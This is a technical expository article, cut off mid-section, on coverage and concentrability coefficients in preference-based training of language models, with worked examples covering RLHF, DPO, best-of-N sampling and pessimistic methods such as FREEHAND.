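# Concentrability and coverage coefficients in preference-based policy optimisation

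## Density ratios and the error added by a change of distribution

Preference-based policy optimisation methods adjust a language model using judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. People, or sometimes another model, make these judgements. An algorithm infers a reward (a score for each response) from them, then shifts the model towards responses that score well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known of these methods.

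The comparisons cover only the responses that people or models wrote for the dataset. Training changes which responses the model writes, and the inferred reward may be badly wrong on the new ones. Coverage coefficients ("concentrability coefficients" in many papers) measure how much the new responses differ from those in the dataset. Each coefficient summarises the ratio of the probability that one model gives a response to the probability that another gives it. The coefficients appear in theorems about how many comparisons training needs, usually as a multiplier on that number.

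### From comparisons to a policy

A policy $\pi$ is a language model seen as a rule that gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$. Prompts come from a fixed distribution $\rho$. A model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so one could analyse it as a sequence of decisions, but most of the theory simplifies this. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) treats the entire response as a single "arm" of a bandit problem, which has one decision followed by one reward. This is possible because the only randomness between tokens is the model's own choice, so the prompt and the tokens so far determine the situation completely.

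When a whole response is treated as a single action, the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the length of the response. Density ratios can also grow exponentially, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If one model gives every token in a 500-token response 1.02 times the probability that another model does, it gives the whole response about 20,000 times the probability.

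Preference training starts from the base model. The training objective measures departure from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is often the base model and sometimes a later checkpoint. The responses in the training data come from the sampling distribution $\mu$, which could be the base model, another model, people, or the current policy $\pi_t$ at step $t$ of training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) adopts the simplest setting, in which $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same.

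To get from comparisons to rewards one needs a model of how people choose. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$ and the chance that a judge prefers $a$ to $b$ depends on the difference:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward gap of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of preferring the better response, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. This probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change it. That amount therefore cannot be estimated from any number of comparisons.

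Reward fitting then means choosing, from some class of reward functions, the $\hat r$ that makes the observed preferences most likely. This is the $\hat r$ that maximises the sum of $\log\sigma(\hat r(x,a_+)-\hat r(x,a_-))$ over the data, where $a_+$ is the preferred response of each pair and $a_-$ the other. In Huang and colleagues' setting, the mean squared error in reward differences falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ comparisons. It rises with the logarithm of the size of the class, and it carries a constant that is exponential in the range of the rewards, $R_{\max}$. The constant is exponential because $\sigma$ is nearly flat at its ends. Reward gaps of 6 and 7, for example, produce preference rates of 99.75 and 99.91 per cent, and telling those apart takes many comparisons. Most important for the rest of the theory, the error is averaged over responses drawn from $\mu$, so a small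 error does not directly guarantee accuracy on responses from any other policy.

With $\hat r$ in hand, classical RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

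The KL divergence is the average log ratio under the first policy, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), and $\beta$ sets the weight on the penalty for leaving the reference policy. If one ignores limits on what the network can represent, this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check it, solve this formula for $\hat r$ and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes the average of $\beta\log Z(x)$, which no choice of policy can alter, minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical policies, so $\pi=\pi_\beta$ is the maximiser.

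Solving for $\hat r$ is also the whole trick behind direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The formula gives $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels from any difference between two responses. DPO therefore skips the separate reward model and fits the policy straight to the comparisons, by maximising the sum of

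$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_-\mid x)}\right).$$

In DPO, the reward model is the log density ratio of the policy to the reference policy, scaled by $\beta$, so an error in the reward is the same thing as an unwarranted move away from the reference.

### Three summaries of one ratio

Write $w(x,y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ for the density ratio of a policy to the sampling distribution, and suppose $\mu$ gives positive probability to everything $\pi$ might say. (If it does not, the ratio is infinite somewhere and the bounds below say nothing.) Two coverage coefficients do most of the work:

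$$C_\infty(\pi)=\max_{x,y}\,w(x,y), \qquad C_1(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[w(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(x,y)^2\big].$$

Both expectations also average over prompts. $C_\infty$ is the worst ratio anywhere. $C_1$ is the ratio one meets on average when drawing from $\pi$, and it equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[(w-1)^2]$: expand the square and use the fact that $w$ averages to 1 under $\mu$. (Some papers, Huang and colleagues' among them, put a factor of one half in the chi-squared divergence, which turns the identity into one plus twice the divergence.)

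The KL divergence is the third summary, and the three line up:

$$e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)} \;\le\; C_1(\pi)\;\le\; C_\infty(\pi).$$

The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of $\log w$ under $\pi$ is at most the log of the average of $w$, which is $\log C_1$. $C_1$ is in turn at most the maximum of $w$, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. Since KL is at least zero, all three quantities are at least 1, and they equal 1 when $\pi$ and $\mu$ agree.

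Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The training data come from the base model, which gives these responses probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The comparator $\pi^*$ gives them probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The comparator is the policy we measure the learned policy against, and it need not be the best possible policy. The next step of the argument uses the last column of the table.

| Response | Base model | Comparator | Ratio | Worst-case reward error |
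|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.0004 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.017 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.193 |

Here $C_\infty=50$. Averaging the ratios with the comparator's weights gives $C_1\approx 26.8$, and nearly all of this comes from the third response. The KL divergence is 2.33 nats, and $e^{2.33}\approx 10.3$, so $C_\infty$ is about five times the exponentiated KL divergence for the same pair of policies.

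The inequalities hold in only one direction, and the quantities they relate can differ greatly. Suppose a policy copies the base model except that 1 per cent of the time it gives a response to which the base model assigns probability $10^{-8}$. Its KL divergence from the base is only about 0.13 nats, but its $C_1$ is about 10,000 and its $C_\infty$ is a million. A small KL divergence therefore does not guarantee good coverage, although a large one does imply bad coverage.

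### How far an average error can grow

Let $e(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)$ be the error of the fitted reward, and suppose its mean squared value under $\mu$ is $\varepsilon^2$. How large can the average error be under a different policy $\pi$? Rewrite the average under $\pi$ as a weighted average under $\mu$, then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[w\,|e|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]} \;=\; \sqrt{C_1(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

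Almost every theorem on coverage depends on this inequality or a close variant. It is also why $C_1$ is the natural coefficient for rewards fitted by squared error. Papers that use $C_\infty$ instead get a valid but looser bound.

In the three-response example, a root-mean-square reward error of 0.02 under the base model can become an average error of $0.02\times\sqrt{26.8}\approx 0.10$ under the comparator. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when the two factors are proportional, so an error proportional to the density ratio attains the bound. The last column of the table shows such an error, scaled to a root mean square of 0.02 under the base. Its average size is 0.004 under the base and 0.10 under the comparator, so the reward model would look very good if checked only on fresh samples from the base.

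Other errors of the same overall size do less harm than the worst case. If all the error is on the first response, the comparator's average error is 0.002, because the comparator rarely gives that response. More plausibly, the reward estimate for each response is less accurate the rarer its examples are, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{\mu}$, as it would be if each reward were estimated from separate samples. The comparator's average error is then 0.074, which is below the bound but still almost four times the average under the base. Reward models do generalise from one response to another, which could reduce or increase the error, but a coefficient built only from the ratio does not reflect this.

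Comparisons determine reward differences, so the theory needs the inequality for pairs of responses. If one response is drawn from $\pi$ and the other from $\mu$, the ratio of their joint distribution to that of a pair drawn entirely from $\mu$ is $\pi/\mu$ for the first response, since the second cancels. The inequality therefore holds for pairs with the same coefficient $C_1$. Huang and colleagues prove the lemma in this form and use it to justify measuring departure from the data with the chi-squared divergence, whose value bounds how well a reward model's accuracy transfers to another policy.

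Because the squared error $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks like $1/n$, the inequality implies that guaranteeing a given average error under $\pi$ takes $C_1(\pi)$ times as many comparisons as guaranteeing it under $\mu$. For the comparator in the example, that is about 27 times as many. More comparisons are needed because the comparator produces the third response half the time, but that response is rare under $\mu$. Fifty comparisons contain 100 responses, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is the third response.

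### Splitting the regret

Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its expected fitted reward. The regret of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$, the comparator's expected true reward minus its own. Adding and subtracting the fitted values gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{comparator's error}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{learned policy's error}}.$$

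When $\hat\pi$ maximises the fitted reward over a class of policies that includes the comparator, the optimisation term is never positive. (With a KL penalty in the objective, it can be positive but is at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, because the penalty restrains the policy.) This leaves two reward errors under two different policies. The undetermined constant in the fitted reward cancels because it enters the two error terms with opposite signs.

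The errors for the comparator and the learned policy behave differently, although they look symmetrical in the formula. The comparator is fixed before anyone sees the data, so the fitted reward is as likely to overestimate its value as to underestimate it. The learned policy is chosen for its high fitted reward, which favours responses whose reward the model overestimates.

Suppose the three responses from before have true rewards 0.50, 0.55 and 0.40, and the fitted reward is correct for the first two but 0.20 too high for the third, at 0.60. The root-mean-square error under the base is still 0.02. A learner that maximises fitted reward always gives the third response. If the comparator always gives the second, its error is zero, the optimisation term is $0.55-0.60=-0.05$, and the learned policy's error is $0.60-0.40=0.20$. The regret is 0.15, all of it from the learned policy's error, and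 the learner gets less true reward than the base model it started from. The coefficient $C_1$ of the learned policy is $1/0.01=100$, so Cauchy–Schwarz bounds its error by $0.02\times\sqrt{100}=0.20$, which equals the actual error.

More data of the same kind may not fix this. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, using a two-armed bandit with mean rewards of 1 and 0 and Gaussian noise of variance 1. The data contain $N-1$ pulls of the good arm and one pull of the bad arm, so they cover the best policy almost as well as possible. A learner that picks the arm with the higher sample average still loses at least 0.075 in expected reward, however large $N$ is, because the single noisy reward from the bad arm sometimes exceeds the good arm's average.

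Applying the change-of-distribution inequality to both error terms gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\Big(\sqrt{C_1(\pi^*)}+\sqrt{C_1(\hat\pi)}\Big)\,\varepsilon.$$

The coefficient $C_1(\hat\pi)$ is unknown before training because $\hat\pi$ depends on the data. We can safely replace it with the largest coefficient over the class $\Pi$ of policies the learner might output, $\max_{\pi\in\Pi}C(\pi)$, which is called all-policy concentrability. Single-policy concentrability is the coefficient of the comparator alone, $C(\pi^*)$. An algorithm has a single-policy guarantee if, for any comparator $\pi^*$, the number of comparisons it needs depends on coverage only through $C(\pi^*)$.

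In the toy problem, the maximum of $C_1$ over all policies on the three responses is 100, compared with 26.8 for the comparator in the table and 1.1 for a policy that always gives the first response. With realistic responses, the all-policy coefficient is too large to be useful. If the class contains a policy for every possible choice of response, the coefficient is one divided by the smallest probability under $\mu$, which is at least the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses ten tokens long, it is at least $10^{50}$. Practical policy classes are narrower than this, but how much narrower is hard to say.

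A single-policy guarantee is much more useful. It bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best policy that the data cover well. Huang and colleagues point out that it also shows that training cannot make the model much worse than it was, because the reference policy has a coefficient of 1 with respect to its own samples and can be used as the comparator.

Methods for preference training treat the comparator's error in much the same way and differ mainly in how they control the learned policy's error. Some are pessimistic, scoring policies by a deliberately low estimate of reward where data are scarce. Others penalise departure from the reference policy strongly enough that $C(\hat\pi)$ cannot become large. Others collect new comparisons from $\pi_t$ so that the sampling distribution follows the policy as it changes.

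### Best-of-N: a policy with a known ratio

One simple method keeps the learned policy's coefficient small by construction. Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ responses from the base model, scores them with the fitted reward, and returns the highest scorer. It involves no training, but it does define a policy, and one can bound its density ratio without knowing anything about the reward. The method can only return a response $y$ that appears among the $N$ draws, and the chance of that is

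$$1-\big(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)^N\;\le\;N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

So the ratio to the base is at most $N$ for every response. The quantity on the left, divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, also appears inside the logarithm of a KL bound in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024).

The averaged coefficients have sharper bounds. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a KL bound of $\log N-(N-1)/N$ and bounds on the whole family of Rényi divergences. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is $\log C_1$, so its bound gives $C_1\le N^2/(2N-1)$, or roughly $N/2$. For $N=16$, the KL divergence is at most 1.84 nats, $C_1$ at most 8.3 and $C_\infty$ at most 16. A reward error of 0.02 under the base can then grow to at most about 0.057, however misleading the reward model is.

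The KL-penalised solution has no such guarantee. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the only general limit on its density ratio $\exp(\hat r/\beta)/Z$ is $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$. When $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, this limit is about 485 million.

Best-of-$N$ is limited in how much it can raise the probability of rare responses. The comparator in the table gives the third response half the time, a density ratio of 50, so best-of-$N$ cannot match that probability with $N$ below 50. Even if the third response always scores highest, it takes 69 draws to return it with probability one half. Reaching rarer responses requires proportionally more draws, which also loosens the error bound.

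### Where the coefficients come from

The ratios are older than language-model training. They entered reinforcement learning through problems with many steps, where an action changes the state and the state determines what the learner gets to see. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, start from a failure of exploration. In a chain of 50 states where most actions lead away from the goal, a policy that acts at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. Their remedy lets the learner restart from states drawn from a distribution $\mu$ of its designer's choosing. The guarantee for their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, bounds the distance from optimal performance by

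$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s\frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the average improvement still available under the learner's own state distribution, $\gamma$ is the discount factor on future rewards, and $d_{\pi^*}(s)$ is the discounted share of time an optimal policy spends in state $s$. Kakade and Langford call the ratio a "mismatch" and suggest using prior knowledge of where a good policy goes to choose $\mu$. In later terms this is already a single-policy coefficient, though over states instead of responses.

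Munos and Szepesvári use the word "concentrability" in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (2008). Fitted value iteration repeatedly fits a function to estimates of long-run reward at states sampled from $\mu$. Errors from each round carry into the next through a different policy each time, so the analysis has to allow for any sequence of policies. Munos and Szepesvári therefore take the largest density ratio between the distribution of states reached by any $m$ successive policies and $\mu$, and combine these maxima over $m$ with discounted weights. The resulting coefficient is an all-policy notion, and it enters their performance bound raised to the power $1/p$, where $p$ is the exponent in the fitting criterion. For squared error, this gives the same square root as Cauchy–Schwarz above. They credit Munos (2003) with an earlier, stricter version that limited the ratio for every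 single transition.

According to Chen and colleagues, analyses of learning from fixed data required all-policy coverage until about 2019. From 2020 onwards, researchers argued that the data only need to cover what the target policy does, and in 2021 Jin and colleagues and Rashidinejad and colleagues published separate papers with algorithms and proofs based on this weaker condition. Chen and colleagues use Rashidinejad and colleagues' definition of coverage, which is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's state–action frequencies to those in the data. In a one-step problem with a single best action, this ratio is one divided by that action's frequency in the data. In both 2021 papers, the weaker condition was sufficient only with pessimism.

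## Pessimistic reward estimation from a fixed set of comparisons

A pessimistic learner lowers its reward estimates where data are scarce. This keeps it from choosing a response because of one lucky sample, and the error in estimating the learned policy's reward no longer contributes to the regret. The effect is easiest to see when the data contain numerical rewards instead of comparisons.

### A lower confidence bound for rare responses

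Suppose a prompt has 21 possible responses. The best one always earns a reward of 0.5. Each of the other 20 earns 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, averaging 0.25. The dataset holds 1,000 rewards, 980 for the best response and one for each of the others. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a bandit of this kind to explain why greedy learning fails.

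A greedy learner picks the response with the highest average reward in the data. It chooses wrongly if any of the 20 single samples has a reward of 1, which happens with probability 99.7 per cent. Its regret is then 0.25, even though the best response makes up 98 per cent of the data. More generally, for any $\varepsilon<0.3$ and any dataset of at least 500 samples, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a bandit in which the best response has a coverage coefficient of at most 1.1 but the greedy learner's expected regret is at least $\varepsilon$.

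Their remedy subtracts a penalty from each average before comparing them:

$$\hat r(a)-b(a),\qquad b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2A/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $A$ is the number of responses, $N(a)$ counts the samples of response $a$, and $\delta$ is the failure probability one will accept. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded samples strays from its mean, every true reward lies within $b(a)$ of its average with probability at least $1-\delta$. That makes $\hat r(a)-b(a)$ a lower confidence bound. With $\delta=0.001$, the penalty in the example is 0.07 for the best response and 2.3 for each rare one. The best response scores 0.43 and the luckiest of the others scores $-1.3$. A poor response would need 17 rewards of 1 in a row to overtake.

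The proof is short, and later pessimistic methods reuse its structure. Chen and colleagues set it out as a chain of inequalities. Let $a^*$ be the best response and $\hat a$ the one the learner picks. Then

$$r^*(a^*)\;\le\;\big[\hat r(a^*)-b(a^*)\big]+2b(a^*)\;\le\;\big[\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\big]+2b(a^*)\;\le\;r^*(\hat a)+2b(a^*).$$

The outer inequalities hold because every true reward lies within $b$ of its average. The middle one holds because $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound. The regret is therefore at most $2b(a^*)$, however rarely $\hat a$ appears in the data.

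The best response's coverage coefficient is $C = 1/\mu(a^*)$. The dataset contains about $N/C$ samples of the best response, so the regret is of order $\sqrt{C/N}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Guaranteeing a regret of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $C/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The learner does not need to know $C$. The same argument applies when any other response is the comparator, using that response's coefficient.

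Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that, when $C\ge 2$, no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than $\sqrt{C/N}$ on every such bandit. When $C<2$, the best response makes up more than half of the data. If $C$ is known to be below 2, a learner can therefore ignore the rewards and pick the most frequent response, and its regret falls exponentially in $N$. No single setting of the penalty gives the lower-confidence-bound method the best rate in both ranges.

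With $S\ge2$ prompts, that conflict disappears. The method's regret is of order $\sqrt{S(C-1)/N}+S/N$, up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound for every $C$. The $S/N$ term comes from prompts whose best response never appears in the data. The approach fails for language models because almost every prompt is new and $S$ can easily exceed $N$. Counting samples is useless in that setting, so the learner needs a measure of uncertainty that carries over between prompts and between responses.

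### Linear rewards and feature differences

Chance can mislead learning from comparisons as easily as learning from numerical rewards. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study a bandit with three responses and rewards between 0 and 1. The data cover the best response well, but a poor response can appear in only one comparison and win it by chance. No other comparison then contradicts that label, so DPO keeps raising the poor response's probability relative to that of the response it beat. For any dataset of at least two comparisons and any $\beta>0$, DPO falls more than 0.15 short of the best policy in its class with probability at least $1/(e(1+e))$, or about 10 per cent.

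That probability is the product of $1/e$ and $1/(1+e)$. The first factor is a lower bound on the probability that a pair which appears once in $n$ comparisons on average appears exactly once. The second, about 27 per cent, is the probability that the worse of two responses wins when their rewards differ by 1.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, showed that greedy learning from comparisons can fail and that pessimism corrects this. They assume a linear reward, $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed feature vector with $d$ entries. For a language model, $\phi(x,y)$ would usually be the output of the network with its last layer removed. Training then estimates only the weights $\theta$, using maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model to obtain $\hat\theta$.

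A comparison between $a$ and $b$ carries information about $\theta$ only along the direction $\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)$. Zhu and colleagues collect these directions in a matrix,

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\phi(x_i,a_i)-\phi(x_i,b_i)\big)\big(\phi(x_i,a_i)-\phi(x_i,b_i)\big)^\top,$$

and define the coverage coefficient of a policy as

$$\Lambda(\pi)=\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\bar\phi_\pi-v\big)\big\|_2,$$

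where $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses and $v$ is a reference vector. (When $\Sigma$ has no inverse, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix.) The coefficient is large when the policy differs from $v$ in ways that the compared pairs rarely did.

Suppose the two features are how formal a response is and whether it cites a source. Every pair in the data differs by one unit of formality, but only one pair in a hundred differs in citing a source, and the two differences are uncorrelated. Then $\Sigma$ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal. The coefficient is 1 for a comparator one unit more formal than $v$ and 10 for one that cites a source where $v$ does not, so competing with the second takes 100 times as many comparisons. If the comparator's responses do not appear in the data, a density ratio is infinite, but $\Lambda$ depends only on whether the reward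 model can generalise to them.

The reference vector $v$ deals with the part of the reward that comparisons cannot determine. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Their difference is $(0,1)$, so the data contain no information about the first feature. With $v=0$, the coefficient of the first response grows without limit as the added multiple of the identity shrinks, even though the first feature does not affect which response is better. Setting $v=(1,0)$ reduces the coefficient to at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

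Even when the comparator has a bounded coefficient, maximising the fitted reward can fail. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which the greedy policy's expected regret is at least 0.1 for every $n>1$. In the same problem, the regret of their pessimistic method falls like $1/\sqrt n$. That method considers every $\theta$ in an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$ that contains the true weights with high probability, and gives each policy its lowest value over the ellipsoid. The minimum has an exact formula:

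$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\Lambda(\pi).$$

The penalty is the policy's coverage coefficient times the ellipsoid's radius $f$, which shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. By the same argument as for bandits, the regret against any comparator $\pi^*$ is at most a constant times $f\,\Lambda(\pi^*)$, so a number of comparisons proportional to $d\,\Lambda(\pi^*)^2/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for a regret of $\varepsilon$. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same dependence on $d$, $\Lambda$ and $n$.

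Fixed features are a strong assumption, since RLHF normally trains the whole reward network. Zhu and colleagues accept that their method may not be usable with a neural network, and suggest that the penalty InstructGPT used for moving away from the initial model serves the same purpose. Rashidinejad and Tian's bandit example is evidence against this, because DPO has such a penalty and still fails there for every value of $\beta$. However, the data in that example do not come from the initial model, so staying near that model does not keep the policy near the data.

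### General reward models and a baseline

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the linear form and allow any class $\mathcal R$ of reward functions that contains the true one. For a candidate reward $r$, write

$$\Delta_r(y,y')=\big[r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big]-\big[r(y)-r(y')\big]$$

for the amount by which $r$ understates the advantage of $y$ over $y'$ (leaving out the prompt). Let $\nu$ be a baseline policy. The coverage coefficient of a comparator $\pi^*$ is

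$$C_{\mathcal R}(\pi^*,\nu)=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*,\,y'\sim\nu}\big[\Delta_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(y,y')\sim\text{data}}\big[\Delta_r(y,y')^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

The numerator is the candidate's average error when comparing the comparator with the baseline, and the denominator is its root-mean-square error on pairs like those in the dataset. The coefficient is large if some candidate fits the data well but badly underrates the comparator.

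When both responses in each pair come from $\mu$ and the baseline is also $\mu$, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument for pairs shows that $C_{\mathcal R}$ is at most $\sqrt{C_1(\pi^*)}$. Zhan and colleagues state the looser bound $\sqrt{C_\infty(\pi^*)}$. The coefficient comes close to such worst-case bounds when the class contains every function, but it can be much smaller for a restricted class. For linear rewards, $C_{\mathcal R}$ computed on the actual dataset is never larger than Zhu and colleagues' coefficient.

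If the comparator is the baseline itself, the coefficient is zero. Both $y$ and $y'$ then come from the same policy, so the average of $r(y)-r(y')$ is zero for every reward function, and the numerator is zero regardless of the data.

Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, FREEHAND, turns this into a guarantee. It first fits a reward by maximum likelihood. It then keeps every reward function in $\mathcal R$ whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of the best, which gives a set $\hat{\mathcal R}$ that contains the true reward with high probability. Finally, it picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline:

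$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\nu}[r(y)]\Big).$$

The baseline has an advantage of zero over itself under every reward, so the learned policy's worst-case advantage is at least zero. If the true reward is in the set, the policy's true advantage is at least as large as its worst-case advantage, so the policy is no worse than the baseline.

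Zhan and colleagues recommend the data's own distribution as the baseline, which makes the learned policy at least as good as the responses in the dataset. Using the base model as the baseline instead guarantees that training does not make the model worse, even when the data came from elsewhere. This guarantee is weak on its own, because leaving the base model untrained would also satisfy it, but DPO does not provide it. In another of Rashidinejad and Tian's bandits, the initial model is already the best in its class, but a good response that is rare in the data happens to lose, and DPO ends up more than 0.1 worse, again with probability at least 10 per cent.

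In the earlier three-response example, the base model gives the responses probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their true rewards are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.40. Suppose the data leave two candidate reward functions, the true one and one that differs only in rating the third response at 0.60. A greedy learner that fits the wrong candidate has a regret of 0.15, as before. With the base model as baseline, always giving the third response has an advantage of 0.09 under the wrong candidate but $-0.10$ under the true one, so FREEHAND rejects it. FREEHAND instead gives the second response 99 per cent of the time and the third 1 per cent, for a regret of 0.0015. It gives the third response as often as the base model does because that response's reward then cancels out of the advantage.

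To bound the regret against other comparators, write $m_r(\pi)$ for a policy's advantage over the baseline under reward $r$. FREEHAND's choice guarantees that

$$m_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\min_{r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}m_r(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\min_{r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}m_r(\pi^*).$$

The regret is therefore at most the amount by which some surviving candidate underrates the comparator. By the definition of the coefficient, that is at most $C_{\mathcal R}(\pi^*,\nu)$ times the candidate's error on the data. Zhan and colleagues' theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

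$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{c\;C_{\mathcal R}(\pi^*,\nu)^2\,\kappa^2\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a universal constant, $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class, and $\kappa$ depends on the range of the rewards. For linear rewards $\log\mathcal N$ is roughly $d$, and the theorem recovers Zhu and colleagues' result up to logarithmic factors.

Zhan and colleagues show that when judges compare whole sequences of actions, measuring coverage one step at a time does not avoid ratios that grow exponentially with length. They give problems with $H$ steps where the per-step coefficient is $C$ and the whole-sequence coefficient is $C^H$. They also prove that even when the per-step coefficient is bounded, regret can stay above a positive constant however many comparisons one collects. Measuring per step was unlikely to help for a language model anyway, because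 the state at the last token is the entire text so far, so the ratio there is already the ratio for the whole response.

### Running the method on a language model

FREEHAND is hard to run in practice because of its last step. For each candidate policy, this step must find the reward function under which the policy performs worst, among those that fit the whole dataset almost as well as the best fit. With neural networks, that means training a new reward model under a constraint every time the policy changes. Zhan and colleagues call the step computationally hard in general and suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty in the objective.

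Value-incentivized preference optimisation (VPO), which Cen and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a related method that needs less computation. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the offline version fits a reward by maximum likelihood, with an added penalty on rewards that imply a large improvement over a chosen baseline. The closed-form solution of the KL-penalised problem reduces this objective to the DPO loss plus one term that raises the probability of the baseline's responses, so anyone who can run DPO can also run VPO.

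FREEHAND finds the worst reward for each policy, whereas VPO chooses one pessimistic reward and uses the best policy for it. Reversing the order of these two optimisations is harmless under convexity conditions that neural networks do not satisfy. Huang and colleagues show that without these conditions, DPO with a supervised term of this kind has no single-policy guarantee.

Rashidinejad and Tian also derive a single training loss, but with a weighted entropy term, and prove that their method competes with the best policy the data cover. They combine it with a procedure that adjusts preference labels during training to reduce the influence of untrustworthy comparisons. The combination beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that use a language model as judge. These results are encouraging for pessimism, but the label adjustment may account for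 some of the gain.

### The exponential cost of lopsided comparisons

The factor $\kappa$ in Zhan and colleagues' theorem is one divided by the smallest slope of the preference curve over the possible reward gaps. For the Bradley–Terry model the slope at a gap $z$ is

$$\sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)=\frac{1}{2+e^{z}+e^{-z}}.$$

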